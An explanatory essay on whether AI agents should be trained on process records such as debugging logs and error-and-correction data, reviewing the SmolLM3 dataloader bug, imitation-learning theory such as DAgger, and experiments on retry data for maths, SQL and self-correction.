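# Training AI on the Process of Research or on Its Finished Results

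## What finished papers and code leave out

Much of the text on science and software that large language models learn from consists of finished artefacts, such as published papers, released programs and correct solutions. These contain the end product of the work without the steps that led to it. A process record, such as a laboratory notebook, a debugging log or a document's edit history, keeps those steps in order, including the errors, revisions and abandoned attempts.

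The difference now matters in practice because companies use language models as agents. An agent works at a task over many steps. At each step it runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, so a transcript of its work looks much more like a debugging log than a paper. Some researchers have therefore proposed training agents on process records, because they think finished papers and code leave out most of what an agent has to do. Whether this works depends on what process records contain that finished papers and code lack.

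### One bug, told twice

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a small language model, on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) over nearly a month. Within hours of starting, training slowed sharply, with repeated sudden drops in the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed per second.

The repair is short in the finished code. Training software reads its data through a component called a dataloader. The engineers replaced one dataloader, nanosets, with another, TokenizedBytes, which they copied from an older project. Anyone who reads the code finds a working dataloader.

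The full record begins with a list of what had changed since the small test runs, which had shown no such slowdown: the dataset was bigger, about 24 terabytes, the run had many more steps, and the hardware might have degraded under load. Neither of the first two seemed able to slow the run, so the engineers suspected hardware. The monitoring data supported this, because the big fall in speed coincided with spikes in the time it took to read from disk. The shared storage was nearly full and kept evicting pieces of the dataset, which the run then had to fetch back. The engineers moved the data onto each machine's own disks. Copying everything to a replacement for a failed machine then took an hour and a half, so they ended up reserving a spare machine with a copy already on it.

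The drops continued and got sharper. The engineers still suspected hardware, so they ran the job on a single machine. They saw the same drops whichever machine they used, which ruled hardware out. The step count was the only possible cause left on their original list. When they cut it from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops shrank. Most parts of a training program treat every batch the same way however long the run is, so the engineers began to suspect the dataloader. They read its code and found that it built one giant index, which grew with each training step and used up shared memory. They switched to another dataloader, TokenizedBytes, only after a test on all 48 machines showed no drops. The new dataloader read long documents straight through, so a single bad file could fill a whole batch. The engineers fixed this by reshuffling the data.

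The long version could teach a model about a situation missing from the final code, in which the obvious fix is in place but the symptom persists. It also shows which tests were chosen and why, such as the single-machine run that ruled out hundreds of GPUs as the cause at once. It also includes the fact that nanosets slows down when a run has millions of steps, though one sentence could convey that without the story.

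The storage diagnosis is the most instructive part of this record and also the most awkward, because a model that learns to imitate the record also learns to blame the storage. The diagnosis was reasonable and based on real measurements, but it didn't account for the drops that continued.

Another bug in the same project shows how much a code change can leave out. After about a trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 was doing worse than an earlier model little more than half its size had done at the same point. The engineers traced this to the way they had split the model's weights across GPUs: every GPU in a group had started from the same random seed. Their fix replaces one line with two lines of code and a comment that gives the reason. It doesn't record that the training curve had looked healthy, or that the engineers found the problem only by comparing SmolLM3 with the older model's saved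 checkpoints. Hugging Face's account was also tidied up and written afterwards as a story, and a raw log would contain far more, though most of it would be dull.

### Why the record is usually missing

Some research is never published. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described studies that find no significant effect and stay in the laboratory's filing cabinet. His “extreme view”, a worst case rather than an estimate, was that journals print the 5% of studies whose positive results are flukes while the other 95% stay in the drawers. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, cite studies in which fewer than 2 in 100 articles on animal models of stroke, or on markers that predict the course of a disease, report null findings. Of 215 neuroscience journals, only 14 appeared to accept null studies without extra conditions.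 Curry and colleagues also note that many fields have little evidence for or against such bias, and that it seems stronger in some social sciences than in biomedicine or the physical sciences.

Those figures do not cover machine learning. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) describes that field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much publishing only successful runs could leave out when agents do the research. In 24,008 runs by 21 models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens.

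Papers also omit much of the finished method. Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when building research tasks from 51 AI papers for *EXP-Bench*, and had to piece the procedures together from supplements and code. A process record would help to supply both these missing details and the missing failures, so if a model improves after training on one, the cause may be the better instructions rather than the record of failures.

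In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that a published paper can get every fact right and still misrepresent the thinking behind the work. The standard format puts results before discussion, as if the scientist had gathered observations without preconceptions and only then interpreted them. Medawar held that a scientist starts with a guess and uses it to decide which experiments are worth running and which observations count. He wanted the discussion moved to the front. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, thinks the complaint still holds, and adds that the data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment performed. For training a model, this may be worse than an omission, because the paper presents events in a false order.

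Authors also delete their own errors before anyone outside sees them. *The Paper Behind the Paper*, a blog post by a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examines more than 7,600 edits in the drafting histories of six papers from one research group. The median share of sentences that survived from one major version of a section to the next was 0%. In one case, a senior author replaced all 54 sentences of a student's section. Because the data reflect one group and one senior author's habits, the exact number may not apply to other groups.

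In *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, Samsonau (2026) blames the workflow of science, which treats a paper as final and has no graceful way to correct it. People hide errors because an error in a published paper can end in retraction. A software bug, by contrast, gets a patch, and the history shows both. Version control systems keep these histories, often in public, but they record only what programmers choose to save. A programmer who tries three repairs on her own machine and saves only the fourth leaves one entry. Liu and colleagues expect fuller records from now on, because a researcher who works through a coding agent leaves a transcript of every instruction and abandoned direction. Companies have also begun to sell their workplace records for AI training.

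### How a model would take it in

Suppose somebody does have the record. What a model takes from it depends on the stage of training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers a quantity called the loss,

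L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole text. Nothing in the sum marks a token as true or false. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of what comes out. From the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large pretrained model goes on to George W. Bush, then to the governor of Florida, then to a law on internet gambling. It continues text. After pretraining on the Hugging Face record, a model would predict the storage theory and the dataloader theory alike, each in its place.

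Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) computes the same sum over a much smaller set of examples that engineers chose for the model to imitate. For an agent, an example can be a trajectory, the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task. The hunt for the dataloader bug, written out with every command and output, would be one trajectory.

SFT also offers a way to deal with the storage theory. Loss masking multiplies each term by a number mₜ, which is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens it should only read:

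L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Masking a wrong step leaves it in the context, so the model can learn what to do after it without being trained to produce it. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a software-repair project, searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the agent's responses that caused them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer and trains on the critique and revision that follow. Both methods need a way to identify the wrong tokens. Unlike an invalid command, the storage theory produced no error message.

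In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score can come from running tests. An RL run therefore produces new trajectories, including failures. This makes it harder to separate models trained on finished work from models trained on process, since a model can be pretrained only on polished code and then make thousands of mistakes in RL.

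### Keeping the steps and grading the steps

Process records, which are material that a model trains on, are easy to confuse with process supervision, which is a way of grading. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) defined process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. The team at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a sample from the MATH test, which later reasoning models have largely solved.

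That result compared two ways of grading worked solutions, so it is not evidence for training on process records. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as a setting in which the learner observes the final outcome and the whole trajectory, including every intermediate state, but gets no labels marking each step as right or wrong. So a model can train on a complete process record without process supervision. Process supervision is also possible without such a record, since a teacher can grade every line of a flawless proof, which contains no error to recover from.

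The advantage of step grading has also looked less certain since 2023. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points to systems that learned well from outcomes alone and questions whether the statistical benefit of step grading is fundamental. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewarding a model only for judging final answers correctly can also improve how it checks the steps. Models that score individual steps are still widely used, although the human labels for training them are expensive. Resolving this debate would not determine whether the failed attempts belong in the training data.

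### The claim under test

In the first version of *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, Cai and Behl (2026) wrote that existing research agents are "often trained only on final outputs", meaning papers, code or datasets, and that this leaves out debugging, failed experiments and step-by-step reasoning. To address this, they fine-tuned small models on a stronger model's trajectories.

This description is a little too strong, given public version histories and the failures that RL generates. The important claim is the causal one behind it, that process records would make better agents. That claim combines three possible benefits that need different evidence. Process data might teach agents to recover from errors, teach them to search, or add facts about what fails.

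Recovery means responding when a fix fails, as when the engineers repaired the storage and the drops continued. A model trained only on successful repairs has no examples of this situation. If process data helps mainly by teaching recovery, it should help most after something has gone wrong and make little difference on tasks that an agent gets right the first time. A short record of one mistake and its correction might then work as well as a long one.

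Search means choosing among options, giving one up at a dead end and going back to try another. The engineers did this when they ruled out causes one test at a time. The order of the steps is important here, so a record cut down to errors and their corrections would lose most of the lesson. But a model could also copy inefficient steps along with the method. For example, the engineers moved 24 terabytes of data before they tried the job on one machine, and an agent shouldn't learn to work in that order.

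Facts about what fails don't need to be in order, so a bare list might be enough, but they hold only under certain conditions. The nanosets dataloader, for example, gave little trouble in short runs, so a model that learned always to avoid it would have learned something false. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem in agents that read failure records while they worked but weren't trained on them. The records sped up progress on five open-ended research tasks, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches that earlier runs had not.

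## Why a model trained on correct steps can fail after a mistake

Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's trajectories is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies demonstrations. Its main weakness, which roboticists knew long before language models, is that the demonstrations cover only the situations the expert encountered. A learner that makes a mistake can land in an off-path state, a situation that error-free examples never show, and must then act without guidance.

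Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated this with a racing game whose track floats in space. A person steered a kart round the track, and a simple program learned to predict the steering from the image on the screen. Extra laps of demonstration did not stop the program's kart from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The program that copied it often got stuck right up against one, a situation that never came up in the expert's play.

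### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from the damage, since in the worst case a mistake spoils every step that remains. The bound is tight, because in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

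Ross and colleagues' remedy was Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then acts for itself. The expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action it would have taken there. The learner retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate on states that the learners themselves reach. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is small, the extra cost grows with T instead of T². On the floating track, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds.

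This guarantee needs an expert who can give a good answer in any state, including states the expert would never have entered. The learner must also be able to reach a low error rate on this wider mix of states, and mistakes must be repairable. If an agent deletes the only copy of a dataset, even a perfect expert can't rescue the run, so u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

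### A worked example

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step and no ability to recover has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. On average, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the correct path (the two numbers are close by coincidence). In a 10-step task, the average would be only about half a step, so a task ten times as long has about seventy times as many steps off the path.

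Now suppose that at each step the agent repairs half of its off-path states. Let p be the long-run share of time on the path. Departures and returns must balance, so 0.01p = 0.5(1 − p), which gives

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 98%.

Only 37% of runs are still free of errors, but a 100-step run now loses about 2 steps instead of 37. The DAgger bound gives the same figure. A repair takes two steps on average, so u is 2 and uTε = 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2.

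Even a weak ability to recover from mistakes helps a lot. If the agent halved its error rate to 0.5% but still couldn't recover, 39% of runs would be off the path at step 100. If it kept the 1% error rate but had a 10% chance of recovering at each step it was off the path, the figure would be 9%.

The example assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which is often false for language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that leaving a model's past errors in its context leads to further errors, and that models last longer on a task when they see only the most recent turns. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect does not depend on model size, but it disappears when models reason at length before answering. The task was simple, a dictionary lookup and a running sum, so the result may not carry over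 to research. Still, it suggests that the problem is smaller for current reasoning models than some older evidence indicates.

### When clean demonstrations are enough

The quadratic penalty is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with log loss, the same sum of −log p that pretraining and SFT already minimise. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

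8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) the learner could choose, and n is the number of demonstrations. T doesn't appear in the bound, so if a solved task earns 1 point however long it takes, length doesn't affect the bound. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T, even without DAgger.

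The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. A learner that would match the expert throughout 99% of the expert's runs therefore disagrees with the expert in only 1% of its own.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more evidence about the expert. Under their conditions, the agent in the worked example could not keep a 1% error rate per step if its tasks and their demonstrations kept getting longer.

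That result depends on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy exactly. The learner should also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise |Π| grows with T. When the expert acts partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T². Even then, Foster and colleagues proved that no method of querying the expert during training does better in general.

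In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert for a simulated walker or an Atari game. The gap grew with length when the task was to close a sequence of brackets, which they attributed to longer sequences requiring a more complex network.

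A small student copying a much larger teacher may well fail the first condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the error then regains a factor that grows with T, and that no efficient change to the training objective can do much better in the worst case. It leaves open whether access to the expert during training would help. A noisy expert is another exception. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that asking such an expert about the learner's own states can avoid learning from trajectories that are contaminated throughout. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T when actions vary continuously, as they do for robots, but language agents choose among discrete tokens.

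So the length of research tasks does not by itself show that agents need process records. The argument is stronger for weak students and unreliable teachers, but even then DAgger supports one kind of record, in which an expert responds to the learner's own mistakes. The Hugging Face account of the dataloader bug contains the engineers' mistakes, and a model might make quite different ones.

### Correcting language agents on their own mistakes

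Recent experiments with language agents mostly favour DAgger's approach. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a student and a teacher took turns at random on software bugs, with the student acting more often as training went on. The teacher supplied the target action at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of tasks, compared with 22.9% after SFT on the teacher's successful runs. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

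Li and colleagues also compared the methods on equal numbers of training samples, using a subset of 100 tasks. With the largest number of samples, the smaller student solved 26% with DAgger and 19% with SFT. They then measured how far the student's token probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. Under SFT, this difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this if clean demonstrations don't cover the situations the student reaches on its own.

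Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had the student model start each task and the expert take over at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. Training on this data, with the student's turns masked from the loss, gave relative improvements over training on full expert runs of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

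Neither experiment isolates recovery from mistakes. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which covers small models that run on phones and similar devices, offers more direct evidence. After its developers switched from guiding the student model token by token to having a teacher correct its turns, repetition of failed actions fell from 74% to 8%.

Training on clean demonstrations can even make a model worse. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained three small models on a larger model's runs in WebShop, a simulated online store. The small models' success rates fell from 24–43% to 15–19%, because they kept searching for items until they ran out of turns. When the larger model instead corrected and explained the small models' own mistakes, their success rates rose to 59–65%. But on a set of customer-service tasks, copying the larger model's runs worked better for two of the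 three small models.

In the same experiments, most of the gain came from the written explanation of the error. In most settings, keeping the wrong action in the context worked about as well as deleting it and training on the corrected action alone. The larger model could see reference answers when it wrote the explanations. Without that information, the students' success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. A raw log of errors and fixes may not include these explanations.

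A teacher may also not recognise a mistake when it happens. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that many of an agent's actions turn out to be right or wrong only later, whereas DAgger requires the teacher to judge every step. Moving SmolLM3's data off the shared storage, for example, looked sensible at the time.

### Learning from the actions an expert did not take

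Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tried to get some of these benefits without a teacher to correct the agent or a score for success. They began with expert demonstrations. At each state in a demonstration, the agent tried other actions, usually a mix of its own proposals and random permitted actions, and recorded what followed, such as an error message or a changed web page.

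They turned these records into training data in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the alternative action a′, by minimising −Σ log p(s′ | s, a′). It is then trained to imitate the expert as usual. In self-reflection, a language model is given the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's action a was better. The agent is then trained to produce the explanation followed by the action, by minimising −Σ log p(c, a | s). In a shopping task, for example, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt exceeds a $20 budget and a $15 blue one does not.

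Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with all three models tested, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. The lead also survived later reinforcement learning on the three benchmarks where the team tried it. On TravelPlanner, where an agent must plan a trip within a budget and other constraints, the shares of the 180 test plans that passed were:

| Model | Plain imitation | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
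|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.7% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |

The methods did not train on equal amounts of data. Imitation used 1,395 state–action pairs from 45 demonstrations, while world modelling added more than 70,000 transitions, recorded by running every valid action at each state. Zhang and colleagues say they gave all the methods the same number of training updates. That is hard to reconcile with their TravelPlanner settings, since one pass over 70,000 examples takes about ten times as many updates as their five passes over the 1,395 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the TravelPlanner reflections, so the smaller Llama model was partly learning from a larger one. But the 8B model gained just as much, so help from a larger model can't be the whole explanation.

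A comparison on WebShop gives better evidence that the consequences of alternative actions mattered. Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of 47.3% when trained only to imitate the expert's actions. When Zhang and colleagues added explanations written without seeing the results of alternative actions, the rate fell to 25.0%. With self-reflection, where the explanations drew on observed results, it reached 58.2%.

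These gains are only indirect evidence about recovery. Self-reflection examples always end with the right action from a state that the expert reached. World modelling shows the agent where a wrong action leads, but never what to do from there. Both methods could work mainly by preventing mistakes, which in the worked example would lower the 1% error rate without changing the 50% repair rate. Retry data, in which a correction directly follows each error, is meant to raise the repair rate.

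## Training on errors followed by their corrections

Retry data devotes part of a model's training to steps the model should never write, whereas text with only correct steps would leave room for more problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested which kind of text produces a better reasoner. They used artificial maths problems so that a program could generate both the errors and the corrections with complete reliability.

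### A controlled test on synthetic maths

The problems, called iGSM, resemble school word problems. Each one describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in the studios of several schools, and asks for one of them. A solution computes one quantity per sentence, always after the quantities it depends on. The arithmetic is easy because it uses only the numbers 0 to 22, returning to 0 after 22. Choosing what to compute next is harder, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before its inputs are known. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, made the same mistake and could not solve problems that needed more than 10 operations.

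To make retry data, the program went through each correct solution. Before every step, with probability p, it inserted the name of a quantity that could not be computed yet, followed by a special BACK token. It then drew again, so two wrong choices came in a row with probability p², three with probability p³, and so on. The average number of wrong choices before each step is therefore

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p),

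which is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5. In shortened form, a passage might run "Define school daypacks as BACK. Define messenger backpacks as W; so W = 13."

Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained some on error-free solutions and others on retry data, but used the same number of tokens for each model, about 39 billion for the easier of two families of problems. The insertions use up tokens, so the retry models were trained on fewer problems, and on fewer still as p rose.

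Training problems in the easier family needed at most 15 operations, while the hardest test problems needed 23. On one of these hardest test sets, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% with retry data at p = 0.5. Average accuracy over all the test sets rose steadily with p, from 91.8% to 97.5%. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating answers, so small differences between models mean little.

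Errors without corrections can instead lower accuracy. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mixture of correct solutions and solutions that were wrong throughout. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong solutions grew, and it was 5 percentage points lower when they made up a quarter of the data.

### Why the model does not learn to make mistakes

At p = 0.5, half of the choices in the training data are wrong, yet the model rarely makes a wrong choice when it solves a problem. Ye and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose there are two correct next steps and eight wrong ones. The two correct steps share a probability of 0.5 and the eight wrong steps share the other 0.5, so each correct step has a probability of 0.25, four times the 0.0625 of each wrong step.

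A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would still err half the time if it sampled in proportion to them. In practice, models often sample at a low temperature τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises the chance of a correct step from 50% to 80%. As τ approaches 0, the chance that the model takes the most likely step, which is correct, approaches 100%.

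The retry counts fit this account. At p = 0.2, the model used BACK fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At p = 0.5, it used BACK between 2 and 4 times, and masking the wrong choices from the loss reduced this number. Masking made almost no difference to accuracy, which at p = 0.5 was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it. The solutions stayed short, with almost no unnecessary computations on most of the tests.

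This explanation depends on there being many different wrong steps, none of them especially tempting. With c equally likely correct steps and w equally likely wrong ones, a correct step is the likeliest only if

(1 − p) / c > p / w.

If everyone made the same mistake in the example above, w would be 1 and that mistake would have a probability of 0.5, twice that of either correct step. A model at low temperature would then make the mistake every time. In practice, people often do make the same mistake. Many engineers who saw the disk delays in the SmolLM3 run would have blamed the storage, so training a model on their records might require masking the errors, even though training the iGSM models did not.

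It is also unclear how much of the gain came from recovery. Each inserted error shows the model a quantity that isn't ready, which could help it avoid starting on such quantities. The retry counts are consistent with both explanations. The model trained on error-free data failed 22% of the hardest problems, so even 0.3 corrections per problem could have prevented many of those failures. Blocking the BACK token during the test would show how much the model relied on it.

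### Artificial errors

For most real problems, no program can list the steps that are certainly wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method that needs only a correct solution. They took a step from later in the solution, inserted it too early and followed it with BACK. Average accuracy across the test sets was:

| p | Real errors | Later steps as errors | Later steps as errors, masked |
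|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 91.8% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 74.6% | 73.1% |

Up to p = 0.2, the artificial errors worked about as well as real ones, but at p = 0.5 the model's performance collapsed. Some of the later steps could already be computed when the program inserted them, so the training data included retractions of valid steps. Masking did not prevent the collapse, so the model had probably learned to retract valid steps rather than just to copy the false errors.

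A third version inserted any quantity from the problem that had not yet appeared in the solution, whether or not the solution needed it. This did less well, with a best average of 93.5%. Ye and colleagues think inserting later steps works because it teaches the model to avoid the main mistake on these problems, skipping ahead. Other kinds of mistakes might need a quite different method.

### Database queries and harder maths

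In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tried artificial errors on a practical task, translating plain-English questions into SQL database queries. They took 9,135 training examples from BIRD, a standard test, and had GPT-4o write out the reasoning steps behind each query. They then inserted later steps too early, as Ye and colleagues had done, and continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on these examples.

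Accuracy on new questions was 54.7% after training on error-free steps and 58.7% after training on retry data with p = 0.2. It was about the same at p = 0.3 and lower at p = 0.4 and p = 0.5. When the program could insert several errors in a row, accuracy at p = 0.5 was 48.6%, worse than after training without errors. Unlike the real errors in iGSM, these errors did not keep improving accuracy as more were added.

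Both models went through the same examples five times, so the retry model trained on more tokens, which makes this a weaker test than the one in iGSM. The error margins cover only repeated answers from the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

Another reason for doubt is that, in one of the published outputs, the model makes a correction that doesn't improve its query. The question asks how many cards by a certain artist are "incredibly powerful", which the database defines by two other conditions. The model writes one of those two conditions, retracts it, writes the condition about the artist, and then restores the one it retracted. The model had learned from its training data to correct the order of its steps, but the order of conditions joined by AND doesn't change the result of an SQL query.

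Raczkowska and colleagues also found that the model was less confident just before a BACK token than just after one. They take this as evidence that the model learned to correct itself. But the program chose the inserted steps at random, so a model that only imitated the data would also be less certain about them.

*LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic errors. Some came from the student, Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4o wrote others to match the types of mistake the student tended to make. The team cut each wrong solution off at its first wrong step. GPT-4o then explained the error and either repaired that step or started again with a new approach. The team kept only the examples that reached the right answer, 88,900 in all.

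The closest comparison is with 88,620 ordinary solutions that GPT-4o wrote for the same sets of problems. On MATH, the student scored 38.3% after training on corrected errors and 31.8% after training on ordinary solutions. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the scores were 79.2% and 72.1%. The two sets had nearly the same number of examples, but their token counts may differ, since a corrected example contains an error and an explanation as well as a solution.

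Concentrating on harder problems helped at least as much as adding errors. A model trained on about 90,700 examples from DART-Math, a dataset of correct solutions with more examples for harder problems, scored 42.6% on MATH, although the solutions came from a different teacher model. When Pan and colleagues also concentrated their corrected errors on harder problems, their score rose to 44.8%. The corrected errors had a clearer advantage on a test in which models had to fix a mistaken solution. The original LEMMA model scored 84.7% on it, and two models trained on DART-Math scored about 80%. This fits the idea that retry data mainly trains models to recover from mistakes.

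### Adding correction after pretraining

Ye and colleagues found that it was much easier to teach a model to detect errors than to correct them. They froze a model trained only on error-free solutions and added a small classifier. Just after the model named a quantity, the classifier predicted from the model's internal state whether that quantity was ready to compute, and it was right 99% of the time.

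The researchers then let the model go back and try again whenever the classifier flagged an error. On a set of problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, whereas pretraining on retry data raised it to 95%. Retrying worked much better with a perfect detector than with the classifier. The 99% figure is an average over all quantities, but when the model had made a mistake, the classifier detected it only about 60% of the time.

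Ye and colleagues also tried to teach the model pretrained on error-free data to correct mistakes by fine-tuning it on retry data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small adjustment to some of them. The model scored 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% after fine-tuning on data with p = 0.2, depending on the size of the adjustment and whether they used masking. Pretraining on retry data from the start gave 96.2%. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues concluded that retry data belongs in pretraining.

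Raczkowska and colleagues report the same failure for SQL. Their best LoRA model scored 50.1%, below the 54.7% from full training without errors. But they used LoRA only with retry data, so LoRA may have been a poor way to train the model on SQL, with or without errors in the data. In the iGSM experiments, LoRA adjusted only the token embeddings and two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. A version that adjusted more of the network might have done better.

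Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reports a result that seems to contradict both. He placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models he tested had not had special training in reasoning, and they often fixed the user's error while leaving their own alone. He measured this "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after the error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the user's error),

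and the average was 64.5%. LoRA training on only 5,306 examples from reasoning models, which often correct themselves in the middle of an answer, reduced Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by 76%. Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, with no training at all.

The results are compatible if Tsui's models could already correct errors but rarely did. The iGSM models had never been trained on corrections, but ordinary pretraining text contains many. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that partly trained models could already correct some inserted errors and improved with more pretraining. Light fine-tuning may be enough to make a model use this ability more often.

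Training a model to correct itself more often does not guarantee better corrections. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B off topic by altering its internal activations. They then used LoRA to train it on examples of getting back on topic, with the off-topic text masked. Training on more of these examples made the model try to correct itself more often, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed the same.

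### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, set a model a harder task. It had to answer a maths problem and then answer it again, without any hint about whether the first answer was right. They compared two kinds of imitation with SCoRe, an RL method of their own. In one kind of imitation, the model copied its own successful revisions, mixed with examples of correct answers left correct. In the other, it copied wrong answers that the team had paired with right ones. On 500 MATH problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored:

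| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful revisions | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation mostly taught the model not to change its answers. This stopped it from making correct answers wrong but barely increased the number of wrong answers it fixed. With SCoRe, the second answer gained 4.4 points over the first, compared with 0.4 and 1.8 points for imitation. SCoRe also improved the first answer by more than 4.4 points, so better correction accounts for only part of its lead.

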